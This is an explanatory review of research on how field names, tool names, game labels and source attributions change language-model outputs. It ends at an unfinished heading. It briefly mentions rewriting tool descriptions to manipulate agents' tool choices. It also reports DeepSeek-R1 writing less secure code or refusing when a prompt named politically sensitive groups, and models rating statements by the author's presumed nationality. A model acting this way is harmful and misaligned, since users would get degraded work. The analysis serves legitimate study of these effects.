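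A person filling in that form might well have done the same, since a list of choices followed by a whole-number field called "final choice" looks like a request for a position in the list. The new names made it clearer what belonged in the field but didn't make the model better at arithmetic.

Other results in the post are hard to reconcile with the 4.5%. A schema with the same field names and types scored 87.5% or 95% with GPT-4o mini, depending on how the developers requested the structured output. Another schema with `potential_answers` followed by `final_choice` scored 94% on 50 questions. Instructor doesn't specify which model or setting produced the 4.5%, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The example is a good reason to read a model's outputs before trusting a score, but the size of the jump is not a reliable estimate of the effect of renaming a field.

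The post also comes close to testing ordinary names for a reasoning field. In JSON mode, GPT-4o mini scored 92% with a schema that included `chain_of_thought` and 65% with one that used `assumptions` and `logic_flow` instead. But the second schema had an extra field, which held a list, so the names may not explain the difference. Removing the reasoning field lowered the score to 33%, but that changed the schema's structure rather than a name.

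### Descriptions in the schema

In an older test with GPT-4o, Mao, He and Chen (2025, *From Prompts to Templates*) had people rate from 1 to 5 how well the content of JSON outputs matched the request. The average was 3.50 when the prompt only asked for JSON, 4.30 when it listed the field names and 4.53 when it also described each field. The test covered only 15 filled-in prompts per version, but the names seem to have supplied most of the missing information.

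In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) asked how much weight models give these descriptions compared with the prompt. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by how the writer argues, for instance whether the conclusion comes before or after the reason. The four labels were invented words (tomil, varek, selmo and drava), so a model had to rely on their definitions. Lin put the same definitions in the schema's description, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. The study tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them both with and without reasoning.

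For most models it made little difference whether the definitions were in the schema or the system prompt, and GPT-5.5 got everything right either way. The exceptions were GPT-4.1, which scored 77.1% with the schema and 89.6% with the system prompt, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which scored 80.0% and 91.3%. These gaps are about six and five of the 48 messages. Six gains and no losses would give p = 0.03 on a McNemar test, but seven gains and one loss would give 0.07. Lin ran each condition five times and reports standard errors of about half a point to a point for these scores, but these only capture variation between runs on the same messages. Both models also did worse with the definitions in the user's message than in the schema, so they weren't giving the schema the least weight.

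The results are much clearer when the definitions in the system prompt and the schema conflict. Lin kept the correct definitions in the system prompt and gave each label another label's definition in the schema.

| Model | Correct definitions in system prompt | Conflicting definitions in schema as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 73.3% |
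| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 93.3% |

(All six models ran without reasoning here. Reasoning barely changed the drops for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.)

GPT-5.5 got about 13 of 48 messages wrong after a perfect score, far more than chance could produce. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored well below the 25% that guessing would give, so it must have been applying the schema's definitions and not just getting confused. GPT-5.5 behaved very differently from its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which suggests that developers have to repeat such a test for each new model. It is debatable whether following the schema was a mistake. Lin counts the system prompt as correct, but a developer writes both the prompt and the schema, and a model has no obvious way to determine which is out of date.

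Adding a field for reasoning before the label helped more than moving the definitions. It raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations with room to improve, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own reasoning already on.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

An agent acts on the world through *tools*, functions that it can call to fetch a weather forecast or send an email. The model receives only each tool's name, description and list of parameters (the values that the tool needs), so the name is useful evidence of what the tool does. When several tools do the same job, no choice is more correct than another, and any consistent preference must come from how the tools are presented or what the model learned about them in training.

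Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured such preferences with ten groups of five equivalent tools and 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. If $P_i$ is the share of runs in which a model chooses tool $i$ out of $K$, its bias between tools is the total variation distance from an even split:

$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

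If a model chooses one tool 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, the bias is $\frac12(0.4 + 4 \times 0.1) = 0.4$, so 40% of its choices would have to change to make the split even. Applying the same formula to positions in the list gives the position bias. A model that always picks the first tool has a position bias of 0.8, the maximum for five tools, and a tool bias of zero.

| Model | Bias between tools | Bias between positions |
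|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Over 500 runs, random choices would produce an apparent bias of only about 0.04. The five models in the table also tended to prefer the same tools.

To find out what caused the preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the tools' text with random characters and measured the shift in each model's choices, again as a total variation distance. Scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, shifted Gemini's choices by 0.45. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description shifted them by 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted them by 0.34. Scrambling the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-3.5, the other model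 in this test, also responded more to descriptions than to names.

The meaning of the text doesn't fully explain these preferences, since Gemini's choices became slightly more uneven after the researchers scrambled the names and descriptions. Familiarity may be part of the reason. When they trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, the model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) showed that providers can also exploit these preferences by rewriting their tools' names and descriptions so that models choose them far more often.

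### Parameter names in current models

The models in *BiasBusters* date from 2025 or earlier. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) ran a similar experiment in August and September 2026 with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools. In a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, the researchers found 169 named `send_email`, which used 78 different sets of parameters.

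They offered a model two, three or five tools that differed in only one respect and fitted the choices with a conditional logit model:

$$\Pr(\text{tool } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the more common version of the part that varies and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's position in the list. A $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by about 2.7.

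With three tools to choose from, the tool's name rarely mattered. Only 6 of 29 estimates differed significantly from zero, which is consistent with a weak effect or chance. The name of the server that provided the tool mattered more often, in 19 of 29 estimates, but sometimes in the opposite direction. When only tool names differed in a task about filing software issues, four of the five models chose the first tool listed 79 to 96% of the time.

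Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. Some of these changes concerned structure, such as packing several parameters into one, but names alone could be enough. In one test, two email tools were identical except that the first called the recipient `to` and the second called it `recipient_id`. The models chose the second tool in only 1 to 10% of trials. When its parameter was called `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35 to 51%. (A rate near 50% doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to the name, because a model that always takes the first tool would also produce it.)

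The word `receiver` never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like an internal identifier, whereas the requests gave email addresses. If so, the models treated the name as evidence about what the tool needs, and avoiding the tool was a sensible guess. The preference disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field, which supports this explanation, as expected if the models relied on the name only when they had no better information.

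*BiasBusters* found that scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least effect of all its changes. That doesn't contradict these results, because Blankenstein and colleagues left the parameter names unchanged.

A misleading parameter name can also stop a model from choosing the right tool. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra field for people to copy. When a request named someone to copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when that tool also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, three models chose it in only 53 to 67% of trials, although the other tool couldn't send the copy. All of these tests ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and the tools never executed, so a model that reasons longer or sees an error message might recover.

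### When a familiar tool gets a new name

A model can usually do without a meaningful tool name if the tool's description is good. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) replaced all tool and parameter names with identifiers such as `function_01` and `arg_01` but kept the descriptions. On 2,501 requests that each required a particular tool, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.0% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 63.7% to 61.5%.

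A familiar name can even lower accuracy. In another test, Tajdini and colleagues added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under a new name and asked the model for the better option. Qwen2.5-3B chose correctly 24.2% of the time with the original names and 41.9% with the neutral identifiers, so the familiar name seems to have led it to choose the worse tool. The newer Qwen3.5-4B showed no sign of this problem, scoring 83.1% with the original names and 81.0% with the neutral identifiers.

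Models trained heavily on one set of tools can be far more sensitive to renaming. AgentLM-7B was trained on records of agents performing tasks, including in WebShop, a simulated online shop with two actions, `search` and `click`. Renaming them `find` and `press` cut its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5. With neutral identifiers that had no meaning, it still scored 75.7, so the loss of the original words can't fully explain the drop. It is strange that synonyms did so much more harm.

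Tajdini and colleagues then trained the model to act the same way under different neutral names. This raised its reward under `find` and `press` to 76.0. But when they swapped the two original names, so that each suggested the other action, the model scored zero before and after the training. They solve this with a program between the model and its tools that replaces every name with a neutral identifier and translates the model's calls back.

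## Priming and loaded names for games and choices

Unlike most tool and field names, the names of the options in an economic game may contain no information the model needs. If a prompt lists every payoff, calling the options Cooperate and Defect adds no information about the payoffs. Such words are *loaded labels*, which carry a value or an expectation. When a loaded label changes a choice, people often call the effect priming. Psychologists use that term for two different effects, only one of which has replicated well.

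People recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one. In 1971, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt asked people to decide whether two strings of letters were both real words. Participants answered about 85 milliseconds faster for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", than for unrelated ones. Psychologists call this effect *semantic priming* and have replicated it many times.

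Replications have given much less support to the claim that incidental words change what people do. In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students put scrambled sentences in order. Students whose sentences contained words associated with old age walked more slowly down the corridor afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with a larger group and infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference. In their second experiment, the slow walking reappeared only when they had led the people running the sessions to expect it. Another well-known result was that thinking about professors improves people's answers to trivia questions, but a 2018 replication in 23 laboratories found practically no effect.

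Semantic priming has a close counterpart in language models. In 2020, Kanishka Misra and colleagues took word pairs from human priming experiments and showed that BERT, an early language model, gave a word a higher probability when a related word came before it. The effect shrank when the rest of the sentence gave more clues to the missing word. The experiment in which a person walked past a cosmetics store looks more like Bargh's, because incidental words changed an answer they had no bearing on. But the distinction between the two kinds of priming is less clear for models than for people. A model acts by choosing words, so if "Cooperate" becomes a more probable word, the model also cooperates more. The failed replications in psychology are therefore weak evidence about what loaded labels do to models.

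### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Wall Street Game

Most experiments on loaded labels use the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In this table, the first number in each cell is the player's own points and the second is the other player's:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
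| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If both defect, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and mutual defection is the only one in a single round.

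Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability $w$, so that it lasts $1/w$ rounds on average, and that a single defection ends cooperation for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect $3/w$ points. A player who defects immediately gets 5 points and then 1 point in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

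$$\frac{3}{w} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{1-w}{w}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w \le \tfrac12.$$

In 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under one of two names. In the first round, about a third of the students cooperated when it was called the "Wall Street Game", and about two-thirds when it was called the "Community Game". The researchers had picked the students because acquaintances considered them especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but these reputations did not predict what the students did.

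*Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) reviews later experiments with similar results. In one, people could turn down a low offer, which left both sides with nothing. They did so more often when the instructions called this rejecting the offer than when they called it reducing the other person's payoff. In another, people choosing between an equal division of money and a more efficient one typically picked whichever the experimenters had described as the nice thing to do. The review also reports that some attempts to make people more honest by reminding them of norms had no effect, and that one made them more self-serving.

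Researchers disagree about why the name of a game matters. It could make people want to cooperate, or it could change what they expect from the other player. In 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this using the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". The name affected cooperation when both players chose at the same time, but not when they moved one after the other or when only one of them controlled their own choice. If the name created a desire to cooperate, it should have had an effect in those versions too, so the researchers concluded that it mainly changes beliefs about the other player.

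Beliefs about the other person's move can't be the whole explanation, though. Capraro also describes effects of wording in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no choice to make. Capraro argues that the words evoke emotions and suggest norms.

On either account, the name of a game is part of the description of the task, unlike the words in Bargh's scrambled sentences. A player can reasonably treat the name as evidence of what behaviour others will expect, which may be why its effect has held up better than Bargh's.

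### From Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square

Labels can also have a large effect on how models play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the payoffs shown above. In the prompt, they named the game, stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, and told each model to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds. The prompt also listed the previous moves and asked for a one-word answer. The researchers then changed the prompt in four steps. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

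| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not mentioned | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game presented as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

(The rescaling doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged.)

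The three larger models kept cooperating when the prompt no longer mentioned the equilibrium or the name of the game. Replacing the labels with Circle and Square, which serve the same purpose as "foo" and "bar" in classification, lowered their cooperation by 42 to 64 points compared with the previous step. This drop is far larger than the gaps Ye and colleagues found when they reformatted the history of a repeated game. The models cooperated more when a label suggested cooperation.

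By contrast, Llama-3-8B almost always defected when the game was called the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperated in about half of the rounds when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task. The actions were called Cooperate and Defect in both versions. The game's name, or the short description that came with it, seems to have affected this model much as "Wall Street Game" affected the students.

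#### How large is the effect?

The labels probably had a real effect on the three larger models, because all three changed in the same direction by a wide margin. The size of the effect is much less certain, because each figure for the changed prompts comes from only three to five runs. With Circle and Square, the cooperation rate of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. The 95% interval around that average is plus or minus 72 points if there were three runs, or 36 points if there were five. Each model also had one run at temperature 0, in which Qwen2.5-32B cooperated 8% of the time, Llama-3-70B 74% and Qwen2.5-72B 100%. The new labels had no effect on Qwen2.5-72B in that run.

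Playing 50 rounds can also turn a small effect into a large one. Suppose that both players cooperate until one of them defects, and that both then defect for the rest of the game. If neither ever defects first, the cooperation rate is 100%. If each has just a 2% chance of defecting in any round before that happens, a player's expected cooperation rate is

$$\frac{0.98}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(0.98^2\right)^{t-1} \approx 0.43.$$

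A change of two percentage points in a single decision would then lower the overall rate by 57 points. The models may not follow this strategy exactly, but the larger ones did stop cooperating with a partner that defected. Against Llama-3-8B, they cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average, even though the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When two of the larger models played each other, they cooperated throughout.

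Even with the labels, these models' cooperation therefore depended on what happened during the game. The labels may have helped two models settle on cooperation at the start, which would fit the explanation Ellingsen and colleagues gave for people. Reporting only the first move of each game would show the label's effect more directly.

Letting the models reason step by step mostly ended the cooperation, even with the loaded labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure cooperation as distance from the Nash equilibrium. The distance is 0 when both players always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. It averaged 0.00 for Llama-3-70B, 0.44 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-72B. If both players cooperated equally often, the cooperation rates were 0%, 22% and 15%. In a variant where the models were told their reasoning would stay private, the larger models cooperated more, and their results varied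 a lot between runs.

#### Is cooperating a mistake?

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, but the prompt described a game of many rounds without saying when it would end. Cooperation was therefore not necessarily a failure to play the equilibrium, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe it. The cooperating models earned 3 points each per round and would have earned 1 if both had defected, so they did well at the prompt's goal of maximising total payoff. No validator can check a choice in this game the way one can check a plan with renamed actions. A label that led a model to cooperate with a partner that kept exploiting it would be more worrying, but the games against Llama-3-8B suggest that this didn't happen.

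The researchers also generated 48 random games with actions called Circle and Square, to see whether models would cooperate without the familiar words. Six of these were social dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation again earns more points than the equilibrium. The three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds. This seems to confirm that their cooperation depended on the words, but the random dilemmas also gave them less reason to cooperate. In four of the six, mutual cooperation earned the first player only one point more per round than mutual defection, compared with two in the standard game.

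None of these experiments attached the word "Cooperate" to the selfish action. That would be the clearest test, because a model that cooperates based on the payoffs would choose "Defect", while one that follows the word would choose "Cooperate" and exploit its partner.

### The evidence inside Llama-3-8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to look for the source of the effect in Llama-3-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. They made up 50 game histories in which both players had always defected, and compared the probabilities of the two action words at each layer. Up to layer 23, Defect was the more probable word. The probability of Cooperate then rose steeply, reached 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at the output. They call the late rise a "cooperative override".

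The late rise appeared in all four versions of the prompt that used the words Cooperate and Defect. With Circle and Square, the probability of the cooperative action peaked at layer 8 and then declined. The final values are the easiest to interpret because they are the model's actual output probabilities. After the same history of mutual defection, the model gave the cooperative action a final probability of 0.36 to 0.39 when it was called Cooperate and 0.15 when it had a neutral name.

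The rise doesn't predict what the model does, so it explains less than the name "override" suggests. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern for the named game, where it cooperated in 2% of rounds, and for the neutral task, where it cooperated in every round at temperature 0. Unlike the prompts in the games, the prompts for the lens left out the model's normal chat format and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the random games, which had neutral labels, the shape of the curve depended on whether the prompt listed Circle or Square first.

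Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also claim that the final probabilities match how three models behave when they reason step by step. The final probability of Cooperate was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.82 for Llama-3-70B. But Llama-3-70B cooperated the least of the three when reasoning step by step. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count its distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, although on their own scale 0.00 means that both players always defected.

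An earlier version of the lens test found the rise in the base model too, which has had no instruction tuning. There it reached about 0.99 and never fell back. This suggests that the leaning towards Cooperate comes from the original training text and that instruction tuning partly suppresses it. That would be consistent with "cooperate" simply being the more common word in text about how two parties should act.

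#### Changing one direction

The strongest internal evidence comes from an intervention. A model's internal state can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took the average difference between the states for contrasting prompts as a direction $v$ of length 1. At layer 22, and only at the last token, they replaced the state $h$ with

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot v)\,v.$$

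This sets the component of the state along $v$ to a chosen value $c$ and leaves everything else unchanged. As $c$ was raised from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of Cooperate rose at every step, from 0.00 to 0.93, and the model's text stayed fluent. Changing the state along $v$ alone is therefore enough to control the choice.

It is unclear what that direction represents. When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the three directions were nearly identical to each other but almost at right angles to the original. Setting the component along the new direction to 30 had little effect, raising the probability of Cooperate to at most 0.51. Nobody has explained why the first extraction found an effective direction.

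Results from the Stag Hunt add to the doubt. In this game, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, while hunting a hare gives a smaller but certain reward. Adding more of the supposedly cooperative direction made the model more likely to choose the hare. The researchers point out that the direction can't simply represent the word "Defect", since that word doesn't occur in the Stag Hunt, but a direction that represented cooperation should have made the model more likely to choose the stag.

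The intervention also doesn't show that the labels act through this direction, because all the prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma used the words Cooperate and Defect. Researchers could test this by copying the component along $v$ from a run with the labels Circle and Square into one with Cooperate and Defect, which is a form of activation patching.

### Cooperation between L and R

Models can cooperate without loaded labels. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used the same payoffs but called the cooperative option L and the selfish one R. They described the game as an interaction over several rounds and asked each model 50 times for its first move. In one variant they also told the model to maximise its own points, and in another they described a single round with no further contact. The table shows how many times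 out of 50 each model chose L.

| Model | Several rounds | Several rounds, maximise own points | Single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

L was always the cooperative option and the first one listed. Its letter or position alone can't explain the choices of four of the five models, which cooperated far more when further rounds were expected. Either may explain the choices of Llama 3.3 70B, which chose L every time in all three versions. But in later rounds it chose L only 13 times out of 50 after the other player had exploited it, so its choices also depended on how the other player had acted.

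The models seem to have responded more to the mention of several rounds than to the payoffs. Pal and colleagues also tried a game in which each player earned 10 points whether both cooperated or both defected, and a player could always gain 10 points by switching to R. Players had no reason to cooperate in that game, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still opened with L every time. GPT-5 did so 8 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 times. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one.

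The 50 answers in each cell provide less evidence than they appear to, because the researchers chose settings that make the output nearly deterministic. They mostly measured the response to one prompt very precisely, and another wording of the same instructions might have given different results.

### Rewriting the whole situation

Some experiments change the setting of a game and not just its labels. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games in five settings, with 300 runs for each combination. When the prompt described a chat between two friends, GPT-4 cooperated every time, whatever the payoffs. In the other settings, the payoffs affected GPT-4's choices more than the setting did, while the reverse was true for GPT-3.5. All three models are now obsolete. Describing the players as friends also gives the model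 information about the other player, so this experiment provides little evidence about labels that carry no information.

The same problem affects a test with a public goods game, in which several players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The program multiplied the contributions to a group's pot by 1.6 and shared them equally, so with $N$ agents in the group, an agent that contributed $c_i$ tokens ended up with

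$$(20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j.$$

In a group of seven, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent therefore earns more by contributing nothing, although each would have 32 tokens instead of 20 if all seven contributed everything. Each round, the agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without this option.

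The researchers then rewrote the prompt as a story about a community project in which the agents made "investments". Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average with the original wording and 18.8 with the story. For the reasoning model o1-mini, the rate of free riding (contributing 5 tokens or less) fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the wording did not change the models' basic behaviour, because o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama.

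A firm conclusion is hard to draw in either direction. Llama-3.3-70B already contributed 94% of its tokens, so a friendlier wording could hardly have raised the figure, and a Wall Street version would have been more informative. The 45.7% for o1-mini comes from one run, while the figure for the original wording is an average of five. In other single runs with the original wording but different rules, o1-mini's share of free riders ranged from 51% to 91%. Besides renaming things, the story told the agents that their earnings depended on how well the group worked together and asked them to consider the community's success. If o1-mini did change its behaviour, it may have been following those hints as instructions.

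Newer models differ widely from one another in how they respond to the same loaded labels. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 490 realistic versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with actions named to fit the story. In one, a defence minister had to choose whether to "limit" or "accelerate" autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the cooperative action 2% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the stories convey the same values as the action names.

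### What could reconcile the results

The two Prisoner's Dilemma experiments differ in more than their labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told every model to maximise its own payoff. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, a similar sentence made three of the five models open with defection instead of cooperation. Models may therefore cooperate under neutral labels when the prompt doesn't encourage selfishness, and the word "Cooperate" may matter mainly when it does. That would explain both the cooperation under the labels L and R and its decline under Circle and Square. But GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept opening with L despite the instruction, so this explanation can't apply to every model.

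Whether a model reasons before answering probably also affects how much labels matter. The largest effects of labels came from models that had to answer in one word, and step-by-step reasoning changed the same models' choices far more than any edit to the labels did. A model that works through the payoffs can rely less on what the words suggest. However, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o still distinguished a single round from several without loaded labels, even though they also gave one-character answers.

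In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing labels alone on newer models. They kept the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but renamed the actions Stag and Hare. The stronger models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, played much as they had with the original names, while Mistral Large became less consistent. However, the new labels aren't neutral, because the stag is the cooperative choice in the Stag Hunt. A model that has learned that game would get the same hint from "Stag" as from "Cooperate".

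In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly defected against copies of itself under the original labels. However, Pal and colleagues found that it always opened with the cooperative option when the options were called L and R. If loaded labels were the main influence on this model, it should have cooperated more under the original labels than under L and R. The two prompts differ in many other ways, including the payoffs, and some of those differences must have outweighed the labels.

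A better experiment would vary one thing at a time. It would keep the payoffs the same and label the choices Cooperate and Defect, then swap the two words, then use several pairs of neutral labels. It would also vary the order of the options, run with and without the instruction to maximise points, and count only the first move. Nobody seems to have run this test on the strongest models of late 2026.

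## Labels that name a source, a person or a test

The name of a game, such as the Wall Street Game, can be a clue to how others will play it. Other names in a prompt play no part in the task and indicate who wrote a text, who is asking for help or where somebody will use the result. Researchers measure their influence with a *swap test*, a form of paired testing that keeps the content identical and changes only the attribution. For example, a model might rate the same essay once as the work of "a person from France" and once as that of "a person from China".

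The name of a source is useful evidence for a claim the model can't check, such as a laboratory measurement. The name should not affect whether the model agrees with an argument in the prompt, or how securely it writes a function that looks up a user in a database.

### The same statement from a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a swap test on o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner (the R1 release of January 2025), Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to an unspecified language model, to one of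 the four models, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

When the statements had no stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Attributing them to an unspecified language model moved each judge's average by less than one point out of 100. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's average by 6.18 points, the largest drop among the four judges. On international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the drop was 24.43 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral Large and 2.64 for o3-mini. All of these drops except Mistral Large's were statistically significant.

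These averages may reflect complete reversals in a minority of ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". If 27% of the ratings fell from 90% to zero and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 24 points.

DeepSeek Reasoner explained its zero by writing that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It seems to have rated whether the statement suited its supposed author instead of whether it agreed with the statement. Grok 2 did something similar when it rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale therefore attribute the effect to assumptions about national opinion and not to hostility towards Chinese people.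 The variation between topics fits this explanation. When the author was Chinese, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement showed no visible drop on environmental topics and was slightly higher (1.17 points) on Gaza. A more direct test would use statements that defend the Chinese government's positions, since a Chinese author shouldn't lower agreement with those if they are right about the cause.

Even on this reading the models made a mistake, because the prompt asked whether they themselves agreed. Anyone who uses a model to grade texts can avoid the problem by removing the authors' names first. All four models were superseded long ago, so it is unclear how far the result applies to current ones.

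### Sensitive names and the security of code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that politically sensitive names made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and sampled five answers to each combination. A second model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's grades for 85 of the answers, this model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

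DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time with no added names, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt stated that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50%.

However, the longer prompt added an industrial control system as well as Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covers figures CrowdStrike had released two months earlier, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that is the matching control, the place name accounts for only 4.4 percentage points. Each version of the system prompt had 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to 68 and 57 vulnerable programs. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.26).

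CrowdStrike also chose this example from 121 versions. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking and notes that the report gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike does say that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects. Those results could be more reliable than the single example, because CrowdStrike combined the names with several settings. But it doesn't describe the statistical test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons.

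Two other controls are missing. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates with the sensitive names, so readers can't tell whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek. It also doesn't say whether it removed the names from the code before grading. A program written for a Tibetan organisation may well mention Tibet in its comments, and the ratings Germani and Spitale collected show that such a mention can affect a judge.

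The names clearly did affect whether DeepSeek-R1 answered. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always fulfilled them. Sometimes it planned the program in its written reasoning, noted that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group", and then refused. Its code was most often flawed when the request named the Islamic State, at 42.1%, and it refused 61% of those requests. The 42.1% rate is little evidence of an effect of Chinese politics, since many developers train their models to avoid helping terrorist groups. The refusals may also have left an unusual mix of tasks among the requests it answered.

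#### A failed replication

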